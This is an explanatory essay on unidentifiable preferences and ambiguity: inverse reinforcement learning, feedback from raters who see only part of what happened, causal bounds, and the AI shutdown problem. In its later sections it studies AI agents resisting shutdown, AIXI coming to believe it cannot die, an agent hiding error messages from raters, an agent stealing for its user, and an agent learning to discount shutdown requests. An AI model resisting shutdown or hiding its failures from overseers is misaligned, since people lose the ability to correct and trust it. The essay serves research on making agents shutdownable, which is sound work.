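An analyst who uses one prior may not notice how much of the answer came from the part of it that data cannot revise. Giacomini and Kitagawa studied standard models of monetary policy and found that when the only assumptions were about the signs of effects, the usual Bayesian conclusions depended largely on that part. When they allowed for every possible choice of that part, all the 90% ranges they reported for the effects included zero. But *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft'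 Sign Restrictions* (2026) applies the same check to the oil market and finds that the part data cannot revise has little influence on the estimated effects of supply shocks.

Their remedy is to keep one prior over φ and combine it with every prior over θ that is consistent with the identified set. The lowest posterior probability of an event is the posterior probability that the identified set lies entirely inside it, and the highest is the posterior probability that the two overlap. Once the agent knows φ, an event that contains only part of the identified set can have any probability from 0 to 1. This is belief inertia again, but only for questions that the data can't answer. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) adopts this approach so that policy recommendations don't depend on a prior that no data could correct.

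*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) extends the analysis to agents that keep only some of the unrevisable priors, and proves that updating leaves the set of those priors unchanged. In Lim's example, a government considers a policy that researchers have tried in another population. The effect there is either −2 or 2, and the effect at home may differ from it by up to 1 in either direction. If the trial establishes that the effect was 2, the effect at home is between 1 and 3. The government will never learn where in that range the home effect lies, but adopting the policy is better than doing nothing under every prior. If the two effects could differ by up to 3, the range would be −1 to 5, and the preference gap would remain however large the trial was.

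Lim also asks when a maxmin agent can safely wait for the data and then guard against the worst case. Suppose the government thinks −2 and 2 equally likely and is sure that the effect at home is zero on average. Before the trial, it values the policy at 0. If the trial is right 90% of the time, the government will value the policy at 0.8 after a good result and −2.4 after a bad one, an average of −0.8. The worst case is a small effect at home after a good result and a large one after a bad result, but no prior in the original set allows both.

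Lim proves that these averages match the agent's original valuations, for every choice it might face, only if its beliefs about θ at one value of φ place no restriction on its beliefs at another. The coin and ball example from the discussion of dilation doesn't meet this condition, because the coin is fair and so the probabilities of heads after a match and after a mismatch must add up to 1. When there are no such restrictions, a more informative experiment about φ is always worth at least as much to a maxmin agent, so the agent would gain nothing by avoiding a report.

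### Every reward fits every behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers people's goals from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function, which scores what happens, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. An observer sees the behaviour but not the reward function or the planner.

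For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner (a way of turning rewards into behaviour) that would produce that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner could produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. Without assumptions about the planner, an observer therefore can't rule out any reward function. Whatever the observer's agent does on the person's behalf, there is a reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

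Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that states the explanation, and they find that several absurd ones are about as short as any can be:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what Leila does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Leila does, 0 for anything else |
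| Takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Leila does, 0 for anything else |

Each of these explanations needs a description of her behaviour and a few more instructions. Any other explanation has to reproduce her behaviour too, so it can't be much shorter. A realistic one would probably be much longer, because it would have to specify the strength of every bias, including differences such as irrelevant numbers influencing what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Under a prior that halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit of length, a realistic explanation that is 100 bits longer starts at a disadvantage of about 10³⁰ to 1, and no observation of her behaviour reduces it.

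Favouring simpler explanations also doesn't settle the direction of her preferences. If we reverse every reward in the correct explanation and have the planner seek the worst outcome instead of the best, her predicted behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. If the reversal adds five bits, the correct version is only 32 times as probable under the prior, and observing more of her behaviour won't change that ratio.

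The argument from reversal is very hard to avoid, since any sensible programming language can express a minus sign with very little code. The claim that realistic explanations are long is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann offer it as a conjecture, based on how much people's judgements of rationality vary and on the long failure to find a simple theory of them. Program length also depends on the language, so an agent that admitted simplicity priors from several languages could have a preference gap that never closes.

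Asking Leila doesn't avoid the problem, because her answer is more behaviour for a planner to explain. Yet people constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about rewards and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think an artificial observer would need some too.

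### What stays open if people choose sensibly

A common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often, and increasingly so as the difference in value grows. This assumption lets the observer rule out the possibility that Leila always picks the worse drink, but the observer still can't identify her reward function completely.

One change that her behaviour can't reveal is potential shaping. Give every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential. If action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, and γ is the factor by which the person discounts the next step, the new reward is

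$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose Leila can walk to work through a park or along a canal, and arriving is worth 10. If the new reward function adds 4 when she enters the park and subtracts 4 when she leaves it, both routes are still worth 10 in total, ignoring discounting. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of adjustment, called potential shaping, never changes which course of action is best in any environment.

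Economists had a similar result. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and Cao and colleagues (2021) with the theorem that behaviour reveals rewards only up to a potential, even when the observer knows how the environment works and how the person discounts the future. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to more general environments, where behaviour also leaves the rewards for things that never happen undetermined. An observer who doesn't know the person's discounting or beliefs can infer even less. Someone who skips a flu vaccine may not mind flu, may care little about next winter, or may think the vaccine useless. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that separating these explanations requires further restrictions. If the reward is known, as when a tennis player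 wants to win the game, behaviour can reveal beliefs instead.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies what several kinds of data cannot determine about people's preferences, even in unlimited amounts. Here a history is a complete sequence of situations and actions.

| Unlimited data on | What stays open |
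|---|---|
| Choices of a perfect optimiser | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and how an action's expected reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole histories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting point, and rewards for events that cannot be reached |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of histories | Rewards for impossible events |
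| Error-free comparisons of parts of histories | Rewards for impossible events, the scale of rewards, and sometimes more |

Noise in a person's choices helps the observer because it reveals how strong a preference is. In the standard formula, a person picks the better of two histories 73% of the time if it is better by 1 unit and 88% if it is better by 2. A person who never errs picks the better one every time in both cases. From her choices, the observer may learn that she ranks a week at the beach above a week at home, and a week at home above a week of rain, but not whether she would rather stay at home than take an even chance of the other two.

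This information is only as good as the formula. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that the assumed model of human choice affects what comparisons can identify. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) lets the spread of the reward differ between answers, and proves that comparisons alone can't determine both its average and its spread. For instance, doubling every average and every spread leaves each comparison as likely as before. Ratings against two fixed standards solve this. If an answer beats a standard of 0 about 84% of the time and a standard of 1 half the time, its average is 1 and its spread is 1.

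### Which of these ambiguities matter?

Two reward functions that differ only by potential shaping rank all plans from the same starting point in the same order. An agent that can't tell them apart has no preference gap, because it would act the same way under either. More generally, Skalse and colleagues consider ambiguity harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result.

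Changing the scale of rewards is harmless by itself, but it can matter when an agent averages over rival explanations. Suppose the assistant gives "likes tea" a probability of 0.8 and "likes coffee" 0.2. If the reward for the preferred drink is written as 1 under the first explanation and 10 under the second, coffee has the higher expected reward, 2 to 0.8. The assistant needs a common unit to compare the rewards, and Leila's choices don't provide one.

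How an action's reward divides among its outcomes can matter even under a single explanation. Suppose Leila can take a road worth 4 or a mountain path that leads to a lake or a meadow with equal probability. Her choices show that the path is worth 5 on average, but the lake may be worth 10 and the meadow nothing, or the reverse. While the odds stay even, the assistant's choices for her don't depend on which is true. If a landslide raises the chance of reaching the lake to 90%, the path is worth 9 if she prefers the lake and 1 if she prefers the meadow. An assistant whose probabilities that she prefers the lake run from 0.2 to 0.8 now puts the path's value between 2.6 and 7.4. The road's value falls within that range, so the assistant has no preference between path and road.

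Skalse and colleagues prove that this can happen on a large scale. If an agent learns rewards from behaviour in one environment, the expected rewards could be anything for actions that have different effects in another environment. The result assumes that an action's reward can vary with its outcome, as it does for the path.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and a program infers a reward function from their answers. If the raters are noisily rational and see everything that happened, unlimited comparisons determine the total value of every history up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where raters see only part of what happened.

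Their rater sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about which history produced it, and judges by the average value of the histories it might have been. Let **B** be the table of these beliefs and Γ the operation that adds up the rewards along a history. Even if the learner knows **B** exactly, comparisons leave open a constant and every change in values that belongs to

$$\ker \mathbf B\cap\operatorname{im}\Gamma$$

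The first part, ker **B**, contains the changes that, for every observation, average to zero over what the rater thinks may have happened. The second, im Γ, contains the changes that could come from adding up rewards for individual situations.

In one example from Lang and colleagues, an AI agent installs software and can suppress error messages. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases are equally likely and values the log at 6, the rater's comparisons would fit a value of 12 for success with suppression and 0 for success without it, or the reverse. An agent that admits both possibilities has a permanent preference gap about whether to hide errors. Lang and colleagues point out that this ambiguity, unlike the ambiguity from potential shaping, reflects missing information about what the person wants.

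Hidden events don't always make a rater's values ambiguous. In another example, a silent log may mean that an installation succeeded or that the agent skipped it. The rater's comparisons still determine their values, because the only change in values that would leave the comparisons the same can't be written as a sum of rewards for individual situations.

Lang and colleagues also simulated raters in four versions of these two tasks. A standard learner, which assumed the raters saw everything, chose the wrong action in all four. A learner that knew what the raters could see and what they believed chose the right action in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck because the theory predicted that ambiguity would remain. In practice, it is hard to know what raters believe. Showing them everything in some cases would cost more, but it would provide information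 that partial views can't, however many are collected.

Lang and colleagues assume a single rater, and they cite other work on raters who differ in ways the learner doesn't observe. Suppose raters prefer the shorter of two answers 60% of the time. Each rater may choose the shorter answer 60% of the time, or 60% of raters may always choose it and the rest always choose the longer one. Pooled comparisons look the same in both cases, but asking each rater twice would distinguish them, because a rater's two replies would match 52% of the time in the first case and always in the second. If the raters disagree, further comparisons won't show how much weight each deserves. A designer who finds several weightings acceptable has a taste-based gap.

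### Changing the circumstances

The assistant can also learn from the landslide. If Leila keeps taking the path when it leads to the lake 90% of the time, she probably loves the lake. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose a series of environments and watch the same person in each. Some ambiguity always remains, such as the scale of the rewards, but they regard it as superficial because it never affects behaviour. If the learner can choose any environment with the same situations and actions, a few experiments remove all other ambiguity.

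Binary search keeps the number of trials small. Suppose the lake is worth 10, the meadow 0 and the road some unknown amount in between. Leila takes the path whenever its expected value, ten times the chance of reaching the lake, exceeds the value of the road. If the chance in each trial is set so that her choice rules out half the remaining range, ten trials locate the road's value to within 0.01.

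*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) also reduced ambiguity by combining behaviour from several tasks. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the idea to games. Its learner changes another player's environment and tries to identify only the strategically relevant features of that player's rewards.

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that even when a person actively helps an agent learn the reward function, the ambiguity remains if they work in only one environment. The claim that an agent's deference fades as it learns what people want therefore applies only to wants that the data can identify.

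Amin and Singh assume that the person always chooses optimally, and varied environments don't help without an assumption like this. A Leila who seeks the worst outcome of a reversed reward function would behave like the ordinary Leila in every experiment. A wrong assumption about human error is also dangerous. An observer who allows only for random mistakes would conclude that someone who tries and fails to quit smoking every day wants to smoke. Researchers have therefore modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a method that starts from noisy rationality and adjusts the planner to fit what people do.

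An agent can also keep its beliefs close to an assumption without treating the assumption as certain. In *Estimation under Ambiguity*, Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) propose a compromise between using a single prior that data cannot revise and allowing every such prior. They keep only the priors within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of a benchmark. In a presentation of the work, Giacomini and colleagues object that the full set may include unrealistic priors, such as one that is certain of an extreme scenario.

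Suppose the assistant's benchmark gives "Leila likes tea" a probability of 0.95. With a distance of 0.1, its probabilities range from about 0.83 to 1 and it serves tea, but with a distance of 1 they range from about 0.44 to 1 and it has no preference. This preference gap appears at a distance of about 0.83. The assistant cannot learn which distance to use, however many mornings it observes her.

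## What can an agent learn about outcomes it never sees, such as those after its own shutdown?

Leila's assistant has never seen her drink coffee, so it has no record of how much she would like it. Anyone who learns from the results of actions has the same problem, because they can't observe the result of an action that nobody takes. Suppose doctors give a drug to 60% of patients with some illness, and 80% of those treated recover. A health service wants to know how many would recover if every patient took the drug.

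Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, sets out an answer, first published in 1990, that makes no assumption about how doctors decide whom to treat. Of 1,000 patients, 600 take the drug and 480 of those recover. With the drug, the other 400 might all have recovered, or none of them might have. So if everyone had taken it, between 480 and 880 would have recovered, a rate between 0.48 and 0.88. In general,

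$$P(\text{recover}\mid\text{treated})\,P(\text{treated})\;\le\;\text{rate if all are treated}\;\le\;P(\text{recover}\mid\text{treated})\,P(\text{treated})+P(\text{untreated})$$

This range is as wide as the untreated share, here 0.4. With a million patients, the service would know each end to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the range would still be 0.4 wide.

The service also needs the recovery rate without the drug. If half of the untreated patients recover, the rate with nobody treated lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so the drug's average effect lies between −0.32 and 0.68. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) works through this yes-or-no case, in which the range for the effect is always exactly 1 wide. Before the service sees any records, the effect could be anywhere between −1 and 1, so the records halve the range. But the remaining range always includes zero,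 so under the unanimity rule the service has no preference between treating everyone and treating no one, however many records it collects.

These bounds apply only when the outcome has a best and a worst possible value. If the outcome were a loss with no upper limit, the unobserved cases could make the average loss arbitrarily large.

Researchers often close the range by assuming that untreated patients would have responded as treated ones did, which gives a rate of 0.8. Manski thinks this is rarely credible unless treatments were assigned at random. A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. Suppose three clinicians' records imply survival rates of 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.5 to 1, and the three groups of patients would respond alike on average. The true rate must then lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6. The result would be the same without the first clinician's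 range, even though it is the narrowest.

### What a randomised trial repairs

An ideal trial assigns treatments by chance and loses no patients. The groups are then alike on average, so the recovery rate in the treated group estimates what the rate would be if everyone took the drug. Suppose 80% recover with the drug and 50% without it. The average effect is 0.3, and a larger trial will measure it more precisely. If 10% of each group drop out before anyone records their outcomes, each recovery rate is again known only to within a range 0.1 wide.

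Even an ideal trial doesn't reveal which patients would have fared differently in the other group, because no patient is in both. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits this result to Heckman, Smith and Clements. If 80% of patients recover with a drug and 50% recover without it, the drug may have saved 30% and harmed nobody, or saved 50% and harmed 20% who would have recovered without it. The limits on these percentages come from a theorem that Fréchet published in 1951, formalising an idea that George Boole had suggested a century earlier.

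A doctor who counts only total recoveries can ignore the difference between the two cases. A doctor who weights a harmed patient three times as heavily as a saved one values the drug at 0.3 in the first case and −0.1 in the second. That doctor has a preference gap between giving the drug and withholding it, and no trial of these two treatments, however large, will close it.

### Learning about shutdown from outside

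An agent that faces the same choice many times can run its own trial by sometimes choosing at random. It can't do this with its own permanent shutdown because its observations end there, so Manski's bounds on the probability of any later event run from 0 to 1. People will still see what happens, and the agent can draw on substitutes for its own experience, but each substitute requires an assumption that the agent may be unable to check.

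An agent can learn something about what happens after its own shutdown from records of other agents. Suppose operators ran 1,000 copies of an agent, shut down 100 of them, and later found that 70 of those 100 copies' projects had succeeded. If the operators chose the 100 at random, the success rate after a shutdown is about 0.7, give or take 0.09. If they chose copies whose projects were nearly finished, the agent can learn much less from that figure. Without any assumption about how they chose, it can conclude only that the success rate would have been between 0.07 and 0.97 if they had shut down every copy. The agent must also assume that its own case resembles those in the records. If it is more capable than earlier agents, or does a job that none of them did, even a perfect trial on them may not apply to it.

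An agent that operators pause and restart can inspect what happened in its absence. But a week's pause may be a poor guide to a permanent absence, since people can put off decisions until the agent is back. Restarted agents may also be a biased sample. Suppose operators pause 100 agents and things go badly after 40 of the pauses. They restart all 40 of those agents to repair the damage, but only 10 of the other 60. Of the 50 restarted agents, 80% find that things went badly, while the rate across all 100 pauses is 40%.

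**Testimony.** The operators can tell the agent what will happen after its shutdown. To use what they say, the agent needs to know how likely they would be to say it if it were false. It can check what they said about other agents' shutdowns, but never what they say about its own, so their statement is an ambiguous signal. For example, the agent might start with a probability of 0.5 that its project will succeed without it, and the operators might then promise that it will. If the agent thinks they are between one and nine times as likely to make that promise when it is true as when it is false, its probability of success goes from 0.5 to a range between 0.5 and 0.9.

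### What a survivor infers about its own death

An agent may also try to use the fact that it is still running to learn how likely it is to die. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied this inference in AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about its environment and updates by Bayes' rule. In some of these hypotheses, the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions.

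For each hypothesis that gives the agent some chance of dying, there is a safe hypothesis that makes the same predictions about everything the agent could observe but assigns death zero probability. Each step the agent survives is evidence for the safe hypothesis. Suppose the true risk is 1% per step and the agent starts with even odds between the two hypotheses. Each step it survives multiplies the odds on safety by 1/0.99. After 500 steps the odds are about 152 to 1, and the agent's estimate of the risk at the next step has fallen from 0.5% to less than 0.007%, although the true risk is still 1%. Martin and colleagues prove that, for AIXI, this estimate goes to zero whatever the true risk.

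This is a correct use of Bayes' rule. If safe and risky environments were equally common, nearly all the agents that reached step 500 would be in safe ones, because fewer than 1% of agents in risky environments would last that long. But the few survivors in risky environments would be confidently wrong, and they would not observe the only event that could correct them.

Watching other agents die doesn't help AIXI choose between the two hypotheses, because the safe one also predicts those deaths and exempts only AIXI itself. An agent can learn about its own risk from other agents' deaths if it rules out such an exemption, or gives it such a low prior probability that a lifetime of survival cannot make it as likely as the alternative.

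The same arithmetic applies to a set of priors. If the agent's probabilities for the risky hypothesis initially range from 0.2 to 0.8, after 500 steps they range from about 0.002 to 0.026, so the gap has nearly closed but the probabilities have converged on the wrong answer.

The gap does not close for actions that the agent avoids. In another of Martin and colleagues' examples, the agent can take an action that is always safe or jump off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its odds on whether jumping is fatal never change, just as an agent that sees draws only from urn B never changes its odds on urn C.

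Martin and colleagues' agents behave as if they were certain that death brings a reward of zero forever. Adding a constant to every reward, which normally wouldn't matter, can therefore change what they do. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death whenever some other action has a positive value. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes death the best possible outcome, and the agent seeks it if all the resulting rewards are negative.

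### Thornley's gaps between lives of different lengths

Either attitude is dangerous if people want to decide when an agent stops. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025, last revised January 2026) proposes training agents that have no preference about when they are shut down. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, ending at shutdown. For an agent that makes paperclips, one trajectory is five paperclips, then four, then shutdown. The agent should have preferences between many trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition POST, for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories".

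In Thornley's definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses that option, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. No improvement to the longer of two lives, such as an extra thousand paperclips, makes the agent prefer it to the shorter one. This preference gap is far stronger than John's, which closed once the sure payment was high enough.

In one of Thornley's examples, the agent can resist a shutdown by giving up one paperclip. For each length of life, the table gives its probability and the total number of paperclips.

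| | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent instead compares its options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown yields an extra paperclip whether its life is short or long, so the agent allows it. This step also relies on the principle that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to shift probability among them. Thornley gives the example of an ice-cream seller who spins a wheel to decide which flavour a customer gets. A customer with no preference among the flavours on the wheel wouldn't bribe the seller to bias it.

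These gaps come from the agent's tastes, so the agent can still have accurate beliefs about how each action affects the chance of shutdown. Thornley counts this as an advantage over schemes that would require a false belief. The tastes can be modelled as a set of utility functions that agree about lives of equal length but add different bonuses, of any size, for longer or shorter lives. No evidence about the world would reduce that set. But preferring an action only when every function in the set favours it would not be enough for Thornley's purposes. In the table, a large bonus for long lives favours resisting shutdown and a large bonus for short lives favours allowing it, so the agent would have no preference and might resist. The agent allows shutdown because of the principle against giving something up to shift probability between shorter and longer lives.

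Thornley argues that a competent agent never treats any length of life as impossible, so its choices in deployment only change the probabilities of the various lengths. The agent has no preference gaps between options of that kind. Its gaps are between options it meets in training, and they shape what it does later.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, train agents for this with a reward that falls when an agent repeatedly chooses trajectories of the same length. Because the agent cannot remember its earlier choices, its best policy is to choose the length at random. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and language models. According to the summary *Towards shutdownable agents*, agents trained this way were significantly less likely to give something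 up to influence when they were shut down, even in settings unlike those they were trained in.

The agent's beliefs can still affect its choice in one way. Suppose that resisting successfully would be evidence that the agent is powerful enough to make ten paperclips at the second step instead of two. Resisting then yields 0 paperclips rather than 1 in a short life, and 10 rather than 3 in a long one. If the agent adds up its utilities across life lengths, as a stronger version of Thornley's condition requires, it resists. Thornley replies that such evidence matters less as the agent becomes more certain of its own power. The cliff example gives some reason to doubt this reply, since an agent that never resists gets little direct evidence about how resisting would go.

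Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that neutral agents perform worse. In his example, an agent collecting coins has two steps left before shutdown and can press a button to get three more. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the extra steps would bring. Thornley concedes a related fault. One of his agents would steal $2 for its user rather than earn $1, even though the theft makes an early shutdown almost certain and so probably loses the user another $100. He replies that people can shut such an agent down and retrain it. Accepting these faults is reasonable if agents would otherwise resist shutdown, but Thorstad's larger argument is that nobody has yet shown how often they would resist when the stakes are catastrophic.

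### Could ambiguity about later events supply the gap?

An agent might not need to be trained to have unusual preferences if it were permanently unsure what would follow its shutdown. Suppose it values continuing at 0.5 and shutdown at between 0.2 and 0.9, depending on which of its probabilities for later events is right. Under unanimity, it prefers an option only if that option is better on all of those probabilities, so it has no preference between continuing and shutdown. Its behavior then depends on how it chooses when it has no preference.

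| Rule | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Unanimity, choosing at random | Resists half the time |
| Unanimity with inertia, "don't interfere" as the status quo | Allows shutdown |
| Unanimity with inertia, "keep running" as the status quo | Resists |
| Maxmin | Resists, and would give up as much as 0.3 to do so |

Inertia gives designers the result they want only if they can specify the right status quo, and Thornley avoids this approach because some sets of options have no obvious status quo. Maxmin makes the problem worse, because an agent that doesn't know what follows shutdown judges it by its worst case, 0.2, and prefers the sure 0.5 from preventing shutdown.

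The preference gap is also weaker than Thornley's. If resisting shutdown lowers utility by 0.05 and raises the chance of staying on from 0.1 to 0.9, it changes the agent's expected utility by between −0.37 and 0.19 compared with allowing shutdown, depending on the probability used. Unanimity therefore permits resisting. Resisting would be worse under every probability only if it lowered utility by more than 0.24. If the agent's prospects improve until continuing is worth 0.95, the gap disappears and the agent prefers to continue.

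An agent that is indifferent to events after its shutdown doesn't have this gap, because shutdown has the same value whatever probabilities it assigns to those events. If that value is zero, as in Martin and colleagues' model, the agent prefers continuing at a value of 0.5. Thornley's trajectories also end at shutdown, so ambiguity about later events can't affect the agent's preferences between them. The belief-based gap can arise only if the agent cares about what happens after shutdown, which also gives it a motive to influence those events in advance, for instance by building a successor.

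Outside evidence can also close the gap, leading the agent to prefer either shutdown or continuing. Suppose the agent values shutdown at the probability that its project succeeds without it, and it trusts the records of 100 randomly chosen copies. If 70 of their projects succeeded, its range for that probability narrows to about 0.61 to 0.79, and it prefers shutdown. If 30 succeeded, the range is 0.21 to 0.39, and it prefers to continue. Designers who relied on the gap would have to keep such records from the agent, even though other people can observe these outcomes.

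A request to shut down is also evidence. Thorstad argues that it should make an agent think continuing is more likely to cause a catastrophe, particularly when people explain how worried they are. Suppose continuing is worth 0.5 unless it causes a catastrophe worth −10, which the agent had thought almost impossible. If the request raises the probability of catastrophe to 5%, the expected value of continuing falls to about −0.03, which is below even the worst case for shutdown, so the agent now prefers to stop.

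If the agent is unsure how far to trust the request and puts the probability of disaster anywhere from 0 to 5%, continuing is worth between −0.03 and 0.5. Under unanimity, the agent again has no preference. The maxmin agent, which resisted shutdown before, now allows it because the worst case for continuing has fallen to −0.03, which is below 0.2.

That cooperation depends on the agent continuing to take shutdown requests seriously. The agent sees what follows a request only when the operators withdraw it and let the agent keep running. If they mostly withdraw requests that were false alarms, most of the requests whose outcomes the agent sees will be false alarms, and it may learn to discount the next one.
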